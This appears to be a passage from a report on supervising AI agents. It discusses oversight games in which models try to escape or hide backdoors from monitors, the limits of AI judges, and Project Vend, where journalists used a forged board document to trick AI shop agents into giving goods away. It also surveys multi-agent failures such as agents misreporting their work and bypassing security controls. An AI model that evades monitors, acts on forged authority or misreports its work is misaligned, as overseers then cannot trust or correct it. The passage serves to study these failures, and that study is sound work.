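The researchers rated each model separately as a Guard and as a Houdini, then compared these ratings with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's comparisons of different models' answers. They expected skill in each role to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play the game at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, then level off when there was nothing left to learn. A simple counting game showed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they used only the parts of the pattern that each game's results supported.

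In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models assigned opposing answers. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides who wins. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the Guard's.

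| Game | How the Guard changes with general ability | How the Houdini changes with general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Improves faster than the Houdini | Improves | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improves | Hardly changes | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Improves slightly | Improves steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improves | Hardly changes | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but a judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time. The judge therefore has almost no skill left at this gap. In the other games, random play almost never wins, so even 10% reflects some ability.

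The results for Backdoor Code are less alarming than the steep rise suggests. To win, Houdini had to write a hidden fault that left the program passing its usual tests, produced a wrong output on one chosen input, and escaped the Guard's notice. More capable Houdinis met the first two conditions more often. But at least in these short programs, their faults that met those conditions were no more likely to escape the Guard's notice than those written by less capable models.

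Engels and colleagues also calculated whether it helps to bridge a large gap in ability in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose Guards beat Houdinis of equal general ability ten times out of 11, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to either rating. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, the Guard's chance falls to 50%. Adding one intermediate model halfway up gives each stage a 76% chance, and both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, each stage has an 82% chance, but all three succeed only about 56% of the time.

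If the game favours neither side, adding stages makes oversight less likely to succeed. In one step, the Guard has a 9% chance of beating a Houdini that is 400 points more capable. With one intermediate model, each of the two stages has a 24% chance of success, so both succeed only about 6% of the time. Oversight in stages can therefore extend only an advantage that the overseer already has.

These percentages depend on assumptions that the experiments don't test. The estimates in the table assume that every model lies exactly on the fitted line and that the lines continue without levelling off. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so a 400-point gap is larger than any in the data. Those ratings also partly measure which answers people like. The calculation also assumes that the stages don't affect one another. The Houdinis misbehaved because their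 prompts told them to, and a system with aims of its own could behave quite differently.

Even if the exact percentages are wrong, the games show that the effect of a capability gap differs greatly between tasks, so no single gap is safe for all of them. They provide little evidence about honest mistakes, because a subagent that misreads a trade survey isn't trying to escape detection and may help find the error if the supervisor asks about it.

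### Judges that don't know the answer

Mistakes by an honest worker are still hard to catch if the judge would have made them too. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) studied this using a new set of finance questions and 1,200 model responses that people had graded. *Unpacking the Biases and Challenges of LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary of the research by the company OwnYourAI, reports that model judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving the judges answers written by people greatly improved their agreement with human graders and reduced their tendency to favour their own work.

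*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, where they scored below 40% on average for substance. Another language model graded the papers, and its marks differed substantially from those of human examiners. One human assessment was that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which suggests why a grader without the legal knowledge might be too generous.

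In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried a small model as a judge of expert reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from law and medicine, where an answer key shows which choice is right but not whether the reasoning is sound. When they rewarded only correct choices, the share of law responses whose reasoning contradicted their final answer rose from 7% to 31%.

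The researchers first had a copy of the original 7B model read the reasoning and reward only responses with no errors. Training with this judge didn't help. The model gave a right answer with consistent reasoning on 51.1% of questions, averaged over law and medicine, compared with 51.4% when trained with the answer key alone. Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the judge's limited ability and limited knowledge of the subjects. The judge was a copy of the worker before training, so it probably lacked much of the same knowledge.

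They then gave the 7B model the much easier job of checking whether the final answer matched the options supported in the reasoning. A reader who knows no law can understand a sentence such as "option B is invalid". With this check and a method of recombining easy questions into harder ones, the figure rose to 58.9%. Without the new questions, the check and its accompanying training stages reached 56.0%, so both parts seem to have contributed. Lawyers and doctors rated the resulting answers 3.5 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.3 for answers from standard training.

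Even checking for contradictions required some ability. Of the contradictions that a much larger model found, the 7B checker found 94%, a 1.5B model found 40%, and a 0.5B model found 21%. Training with the 1.5B checker produced more superficial answers, which were easier for that checker to read.

### What can stand in for expertise

A judge who has a reference answer, such as an answer key, only has to compare texts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions about statutes, found that two people could grade reliably without specialist legal training when they had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

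In the same study, a language model's grades agreed with the human grades on 88.3% of the answers. It accepted 85% of the answers that people considered right and 3% of those they considered wrong. Most of its mistakes were rejections of answers that fitted the facts but were less specific than the official ones. The mathematics checker in *Checking the Checkers* accepted a similar share of right answers (84%) but far more of the wrong ones (34%), although the tasks differ. On factual questions with a known target answer, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with a person on 98% to 100% of answers.

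Longer answers are harder to compare with a reference, because a good legal essay can differ from it in many ways. *GreekBarBench* (2025), a set of questions from Greek bar exams, gives the judge a separate marking guide for each question, with passages marked to show what to look for. Because the guides may not be enough, it also provides a way to test whether a judge's marks match those of human experts. For the trailer company, a lawyer could write a similar guide listing the subjects that a memo on selling trailers must cover, such as children's safety, labelling and refunds, and an orchestrator could check every new memo against it. The orchestrator would notice if the section on children's safety was missing, but not if that section gave the wrong rule.

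A judge that runs tests on a program also relies on someone else's expertise, and can miss errors that the tests don't cover. Unlike a reference answer or a test, a consistency check doesn't need an expert for each question. It can show that an answer contradicts itself, or that a total doesn't match the figures above it, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues' results in law make it possible to calculate how much such a check would help a supervisor that accepted only consistent responses.

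| How the model was trained | Right answers: consistent / all | Wrong answers: consistent / all | Accuracy before the check | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key only | 951 / 1,236 | 513 / 878 | 58.5% | 65.0% |
| With the full *CLARITY* method | 1,150 / 1,192 | 840 / 922 | 56.4% | 57.8% |

When a model is trained only on the answer key, contradictions in its responses help identify wrong answers, and rejecting inconsistent responses raises accuracy by 6.5 points. Training on consistency removes most contradictions from both right and wrong answers, so the check then passes 91% of the wrong answers and raises accuracy by only 1.4 points. The model's reasoning becomes easier to trust as an account of its answer, but its consistency is weaker evidence that the answer is right. A supervisor that uses a consistency check to catch errors may do better with a worker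 that was never trained on that check.

### Errors that judge and worker share

A judge might also solve each problem itself and accept the worker's answer only if the two answers match. This can work well even if the judge is no better than the worker, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose each is right on 70 of 100 questions, and each question has many possible wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on about 49 questions and they almost never give the same wrong answer, so nearly all the answers the judge accepts are right.

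Now suppose that the judge is still right on 70 questions but makes the same mistake as the worker on 20 of the 30 that the worker gets wrong. The judge is right on the other ten, and on 60 of the worker's 70 right answers. It therefore accepts 80 answers, of which 60, or 75%, are right. The judge's skill hasn't changed, but its check now raises accuracy by five percentage points instead of nearly 30. It also accepts many more answers, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that the system is working better.

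Shared training makes such overlaps likely. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data, and that a person overseeing a far more capable AI might face different kinds of failure. This similarity may have made the judge less likely to spot some errors, but it could also have helped it follow the solver's reasoning.

Adding more judges helps only if they differ. Carro and colleagues had groups of model judges discuss their verdicts. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority switched from the right answer to a wrong one more often than from a wrong answer to the right one. This happened even when the judges who started with the right answer were more confident. In diverse groups, the pattern reversed. A company that wants a second opinion on a legal memo would therefore do better to use a different model, or the same model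 with different documents, than another copy of the first.

Tests of a judge can also miss shared errors. In one benchmark from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people graded 15 of the 54 groups of examples. A strong model, tuned to match the human scores, graded the other 39. The paper acknowledges that most of the benchmark measures agreement with a model, not with people. If that model and the judge being tested both overlook repealed laws, the judge loses no marks for the error.

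Supervisors can correct for errors whose rates they know. If a judge accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, a worker's true accuracy is

p = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)

At the mathematics checker's error rates, for example, a legal agent with a 74% pass rate is right 80% of the time. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds such error rates into its estimates and lets them vary between kinds of output. The variation matters when a judge accepts more mistakes from a persuasive agent than from a less persuasive one.

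Someone has to measure those rates against correct answers, and a model judge can save only some of that work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. A lawyer would have to grade about 150 memos from each legal agent to tell 80% accuracy from 70%, and such a judge could at best reduce that to about 75.

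## An AI manager over an AI shopkeeper: Project Vend

A judge built on the same model as its worker may approve the worker's mistakes. Project Vend put such a pair in charge of a real business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first a single AI agent ran the shop and lost money. The agent later got an AI manager and the shop became profitable, though probably not because of the manager.

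### Phase one: a shopkeeper on its own

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The shopkeeper, an agent called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, an office messaging program. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

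Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at trading. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Ignorance of retail doesn't explain this well, because Claudius had already reached the right conclusion. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and also blamed its limited tools and memory. The company thought most of these faults could be fixed and that AI middle managers were "plausibly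 on the horizon".

### What the manager could see and decide

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the shopkeeper, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Its manager was an agent called Seymour Cash, which had the title of chief executive and ran on the same model. Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel where the two discussed business.

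In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, or 208% of the target, and set a goal of $15,000 for the quarter. Cash also required its own approval for all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin (the share of the price left after costs) below 50%. A human shop manager might well set similar rules. Cash was less careful with its arithmetic, since the revenue so far and the remaining gap it reported add up to $14,936.45, not $15,000.

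These rules gave Cash formal authority over every discount. But Cash received most requests through Claudius, the agent proposing to grant them, and Anthropic mentions no separate check on customers' claims.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

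Anthropic doesn't report how many of those requests deserved approval. Suppose half did and Cash approved all of them. To reach 89% overall, it must also have approved

(0.89 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 78%

of the requests it should have refused. The share of approved requests that were justified would then be 56%, barely better than the 50% that Claudius would have achieved with no manager at all. Cash's approvals would reflect good judgement only if nearly nine in ten requests were reasonable, which seems unlikely given Claudius's history.

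The switch from discounts to refunds could have cost the shop money. Suppose that each month 100 customers used to get $2 off a $10 item and ten got a full refund. Cutting the discounts by 80% would save $160, but tripling the refunds would lose $200. A manager that tracked only discounts would see a success. Anthropic gives only the proportions, so the real balance may have been better. It says the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive.

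The minimum margin doesn't seem to have had much effect either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's sales charts, in which the best-selling product, a stress ball, had a margin of just over 40% and branded hats sold at a loss of about 50%. Some of those sales may have come before the rule. Cash and Claudius also sometimes exchanged ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night, until Anthropic's staff curbed this with firmer prompts.

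### Why the shop began to make money

The shop made a profit every week from October 2025, according to The Decoder. By then Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed almost everything about the shop.

| Change | What it involved | Anthropic's view of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models | Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, in place of 3.7 | One of several changes that helped |
| Tools | Customer records, the cost of each item in stock, a web browser, payment before ordering | Helped a lot |
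| Required procedures | Checking prices and delivery times before quoting them | Among the most effective changes |
| Specialist worker | An agent called Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise | More successful than adding the manager |
| Manager | Seymour Cash set targets and approved requests | Not much help, and perhaps a hindrance |

Anthropic's staff also improved the prompts, and customers grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic kept adjusting the system throughout and says there was no clean break between the two phases. It did not run a comparison shop with the same models and tools but without Cash, so its ranking of the causes is the informed opinion of people who watched the shop every day.

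A procedure required Claudius to check an item's cost before quoting a price, and the new tools let it do so. Claudius only had to look up facts about the product, and didn't need to know more about retail in general. People had written the procedure after seeing what went wrong in phase one, as with the rules of thumb in Anthropic's research system. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institutional memory that stops employees from repeating common mistakes.

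Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to a clear division of work, in which Clothius handled merchandise and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Cash's role overlapped much more with Claudius's, because both agents decided whether to give the same customer the same favour.

### A forged board meeting

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in an article republished by To Vima. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

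The first version of Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, ran on Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager. Katherine Long, a reporter, talked it into a day of free goods after more than 140 messages. One of her colleagues then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which the colleague had invented, and that it had to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

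The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and put Seymour Cash in charge. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long then showed Claudius a forged document that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She added fake minutes of a meeting in which the board suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash, which accepted the news after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

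To resist this, Cash needed to know who could change its orders and to check with them, which takes no knowledge of retail. It could have found out whether the board existed by sending one message to Andon Labs, which had set up the system. Instead, Cash discussed the document with the agent that had just relayed it. In Anthropic's office, Claudius had been just as gullible about authority. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius eventually announced that Mihir himself was the chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to step in.

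Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals in the newsroom because its context had filled up with conversations. A separate manager could in principle help by keeping the original instructions in view while the shopkeeper deals with hundreds of messages. But it loses that advantage if it spends its time in long conversations with the shopkeeper. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than its public versions, so those versions may be harder to fool than the trial suggests.

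### Ignorance, poor information or a shared wish to please

Some of the manager's mistakes came from a lack of knowledge. An engineer at Anthropic asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Cash called the idea "brilliant" and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, but dropped the plan when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Most experienced shopkeepers wouldn't know that law either, but they might ask a lawyer before signing an unusual contract.

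Avoiding most of the costly mistakes required no special knowledge. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 that held a "happy hour" with everything priced at $1. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent could have calculated the losses earlier, but it did so only after someone asked whether this was financially viable. It found that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

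Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking whether its plans were feasible could correct its behaviour. A manager could do this without retail expertise, by asking what each favour would cost. Cash's own rules show that it understood the point of such questions, yet it approved eight requests for every one it refused. A disposition it shared with Claudius explains this better than ignorance does. Anthropic similarly says that Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots because they were the same model, and that training models to be helpful probably caused many of the problems.

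A model from another company might not have been much stricter. Andon Labs had tried six models in its vending machines by August 2025 and described all its agents as "very sycophantic", meaning too eager to please. Refusing by default and requiring a reason for each exception might work better.

The forged document is a different problem, because even a strict manager would need independent information to know that the board didn't exist. Anthropic could test the explanations separately by giving the 900 or more requests that Cash handled to several other managers. One could run on a different model, another could have stricter instructions, and another could have access to sales records and the customers' original messages. Anthropic could then judge their decisions against those of an experienced human manager.

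The workers didn't correct the manager either. In one Andon Labs deployment, two agents ran daily operations under an AI chief executive for months, and neither ever tried to overrule or sidestep its decisions. Andon Labs presents this as a sign of stable power relations, which is reassuring about the risk of agents seizing control, but the same deference could leave a chief executive's mistakes uncorrected. When Andon Labs' staff were slow to handle some refunds in that deployment, the chief executive wrote about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. It only needed to wait or ask again, because the refunds were a job for people.

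### AI managers of human workers

Andon Labs has since put AI agents in charge of people. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a $100,000 budget and rent of $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. Rent would account for $30,000 of that. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers as merchandise and often restocked products that weren't selling. Luna was as lenient with employees as Claudius had been with customers, and granted days off even when this meant closing the shop.

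One employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, the manager, had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

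In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, the agent Luna writes that it makes most decisions alone and asks "the Board" when it meets a broken tool, a missing capability or a strategic uncertainty. The employee's lateness was none of these. Luna had the relevant rule in its notes but had forgotten it, so it had no reason to look for the rule or to ask.

Mona, an AI that runs on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) found that by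 June, after less than three months, the café had 18,486 of its original 300,000 kronor left. New cafés have large initial costs, so the loss is only a rough measure of Mona's management.

Luna's leniency makes it more plausible that eagerness to please was a large part of Cash's problem, since a newer model was eager to please employees as well as customers. Mona's orders are stronger evidence than Project Vend that knowledge of the work matters. A manager that buys ingredients has to know what the kitchen can do with them or ask before ordering, and the baristas could have told Mona about the eggs in advance. But Luna and Mona manage people, so their results can't show whether a manager built on a different model would have refused more of Claudius's requests.

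## How failures in delegated work are found and corrected

Anthropic's staff found most of Project Vend's failures by watching the shop every day. Few companies could watch all their agents that closely, so researchers have begun to collect records of failed jobs and sort them by what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems. Each trace records everything the agents wrote and did during a job.

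Experts began with 150 traces and refined their definitions of each type of failure until people who labelled the same traces separately agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88). The resulting taxonomy, MAST, lists 14 types of failure. The researchers compared a language model's labels with human ones and used the model to label the full set of traces.

MAST puts about 44% of the failures under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents and 24% under verification. These are shares of all labelled failures, not of jobs, and one trace can contain several failures. Regrouping the 14 kinds of failure by what the agents should have done differently helps show what a supervisor needs to know.

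| What the agents got wrong | Kinds of failure in MAST | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when the job is over (12.4%), stopping too early (6.2%) | 34.3% |
| Keeping to the brief | Disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), drifting off the task (7.4%), stepping outside a role (1.5%) | 20.7% |
| Checking | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) | 17.3% |
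| Sharing information | Not asking for clarification (6.8%), losing the history (2.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) | 14.6% |
| Following through | Doing something other than what their own reasoning concluded (13.2%) | 13.2% |

Specialist knowledge would have helped most with checking. In one job, a team of agents wrote a chess program that compiled but failed in use because nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. Someone who knows chess could write that check without being able to write the program.

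Correcting most of the other failures required no such knowledge. In another job, a supervisor asked a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent had read that the username had to be in a particular format but didn't mention this, and the supervisor didn't ask. The two agents gave up after several failed attempts. A supervisor that knew nothing about phones could have asked what the login required.

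Checking failures and unasked questions together make up only about 24% of the total, and some of them may not have come from ignorance of the subject. MAST can't show how often expertise would have prevented a failure, because none of its 14 kinds of failure covers a worker that gets a fact or a law wrong. The systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* also ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the proportions may be different for newer models.

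Cemri and colleagues also tried two repairs on ChatDev, a team of agents that play the roles in a software company. Neither repair gave the agents new knowledge of programming. When only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, the share of successful programs rose by 9.4 percentage points. When the researchers added a check of the finished program against the purpose of the task, it rose by 15.6 points. The test used only about 30 tasks, so those gains come to roughly three and five programs.

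All seven systems kept their agents in a shared workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each hold private information and adds failures that are not in MAST. Two of them, "undiscovered capability" and "wording-driven discovery", are allocation failures. Judging by their names, the first means that a suitable worker goes unnoticed, and the second means that the choice of worker depends on how a description is worded.

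### What users complain about

People who delegate to agents report a similar mix of problems. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 on eight Reddit forums. A language model found delegation failures in 4,367 of them. In a test sample, it was rarely wrong when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that people had found.

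The posts contained 6,623 separate accounts of failure, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds. The most common complaint (15.4%) was that an agent kept running without making progress. One agent, according to its user, apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself. The next most common complaints were that an agent ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course of work (11.5%) or reported work it hadn't done (10.3%). Only 0.6% of the accounts concerned agents that created unnecessary subagents or gave them too much access.

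These percentages measure what people write about, which is a poor guide to the failures they experience. The researchers therefore asked 73 experienced users about the same failures, giving each short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds. The survey ranking had almost no relation to the Reddit ranking. Users also had trouble recalling failures without prompting. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific delegation failure, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people later asked about it had experienced it.

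Users tended to rate more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. Imagination may explain part of this, since people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. But users can't report a failure they never noticed. Only five of 17 said an agent had bypassed a security control, and the true number could be higher.

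The most common long-term remedy was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies that experienced users described. They tightened permissions when an agent had overstepped its authority and added manual checks when it had misreported its work. One participant stopped relying on the agent's summaries and began reading the list of changes to the code before accepting them. A supervisor with very little programming skill could see from such a list that an agent had altered files nobody had mentioned, but would need much more skill to see that a change to the right file was wrong.

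Mittal and colleagues excluded failures of ability, such as an agent being unable to solve a coding problem. Like MAST, their study covers how agents conduct delegated work and provides little evidence of how often they lack the knowledge to do it. The results suggest that deciding when work should stop is becoming a bigger part of the supervisor's job. Over the 18 months, the share of failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share involving wasted effort or poor decisions about when to stop rose. The researchers suggest that people now give agents longer jobs because the agents follow instructions better.

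### How errors spread under a central supervisor

One agent's error does more damage when other agents build on it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents adopted it. In a chain, where each agent works from the previous one's output, the error spread step by step. An agent that hears from several colleagues is more likely to adopt an error. If each colleague who has adopted it has a 30% chance of passing it on, an agent with three such colleagues has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of adopting it.

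A central supervisor can interrupt this spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results at the end. In centralised teams, an orchestrator received the workers' results. In decentralised teams, the agents talked directly to one another. Hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and direct contact between agents. The study tested 260 combinations of team, model and task, with nine models from three companies and tasks ranging from financial analysis to software repair. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

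Kim and colleagues found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, compared with a single agent. They measured errors within the traces, so the figures describe how mistakes multiply during the work. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because if a single agent failed 10% of its tasks, an independent team would have to fail 172%. The researchers credit the lower figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator, which can catch mistakes before combining the results. Even with an orchestrator, though, teams amplified errors well beyond the level of a single agent.

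A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) helps show why a coordinator matters. Each of n workers makes an error with probability p, the coordinator catches each error with probability d, and the job fails if any error survives. If the coordinator also corrects what it catches, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With ten workers that each err 10% of the time, the job fails 65% of the time if nobody checks. A coordinator that catches three in four errors reduces the failure rate to 22%. When errors are rare, catching about three in four also gives roughly the ratio of 17.2 to 4.4, although Kim and colleagues did not calculate their figures this way.

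In the formula for accepted results, the chance of catching an error is 1 − b, so it depends on the coordinator's judging skill. However, some errors take little skill to catch, such as when two workers give different prices for the same trailer.

Catching errors doesn't guarantee a better outcome, however. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coordination, which uses up part of a fixed budget and leaves each agent less for reasoning. On such tasks, it may be best to stop delegating and use a single agent.

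A supervisor can also pass errors on. In a case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents working in sequence settled on a confident probability without checking that the evidence they had received was substantive. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends checks in the instructions each agent receives, in the handoffs between agents, and in the criteria for finishing. A check at the handoff might have caught the empty evidence. A check of the whole trailer report would be more likely to catch a sales-tax mismatch between two parts that are each correct.

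### Which agent, and at which step

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding out where a failed job went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The systems were answering questions that mostly required web research. Software generated all of the systems except Microsoft's Magentic-One, which people designed.

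Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming that the agents then acted correctly. If several errors qualify, they blame the earliest. Suppose the trailer company's orchestrator briefs the legal subagent without mentioning that the trailer carries children, the subagent writes a memo on luggage trailers, and the orchestrator accepts it. Correcting any of these three steps could save the report, so the decisive error is the incomplete brief, which came first.

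This is a sensible rule for preventing the next failure, but it can hide a second weakness. The orchestrator in this example also needs to check memos better, and a perfect brief would have concealed that. Blaming the last visible error, on the other hand, confuses the place where someone detected a failure with its cause, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model, usually GPT-4o, to find the decisive error. The model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over both types of system, with and without the right answer to the original question.

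| Method | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% for identifying the exact step, but no single method achieved both. A model that saw the whole log was better at identifying the agent, while one that read the log a little at a time was better at finding the step. On Magentic-One's logs, a combined method that first chose an agent and then examined only that agent's steps found the correct step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the step-by-step method alone. The combined method used about 149,000 tokens per failure.

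The results are worse when nobody knows the right answer yet, which is the situation a working supervisor faces. On the generated systems' logs, all three methods then did worse than random guessing. None found the decisive step more than 16.6% of the time, while a random guess found it 19.1% of the time because the logs had at most ten steps.

People also find it hard to locate the error. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. When a web agent failed to return a fact, they had to repeat part of its work by visiting the websites to see whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

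Later methods are better at locating faults. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several, including A2P, which has a model reason about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), which introduced A2P, reported that the method found the right step in 47.5% of failures by generated systems and 29.3% of Magentic-One's. AgenTracer trains an 8B model on logs in which the fault's location is known because researchers either planted the fault or replayed the run with one action changed. Finding faults therefore seems to be a skill that a model can learn separately, like delegating. But a supervisor relying on A2P would still look at the wrong step more than half the time, even for the generated systems, where it scored higher.

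Attribution is more useful for repairing a system than for correcting a single job. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors in Magentic-One's failures, although they were often wrong about individual cases. A developer could use that result to improve the web agent, but an orchestrator halfway through a report would need another way to decide what to do next.

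### Magentic-One's two ledgers

Magentic-One, which Fourney and colleagues at Microsoft described in 2024, has an explicit procedure for finding and correcting failures. Its orchestrator directs one worker that browses the web, one that reads files, one that writes programs and one that runs them. The models it first used are now old, but the procedure doesn't depend on them.

Before any work starts, the orchestrator writes a task ledger that lists the facts it has been given, the facts to look up, the facts to work out, and its own educated guesses, followed by a plan. For the trailer report, the company's costs would be given facts, Portuguese safety rules would need looking up, the break-even date would need working out, and a rough idea of demand would be a guess. The orchestrator can keep guesses apart from facts without knowing anything about trailers, as long as it records where each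 statement came from.

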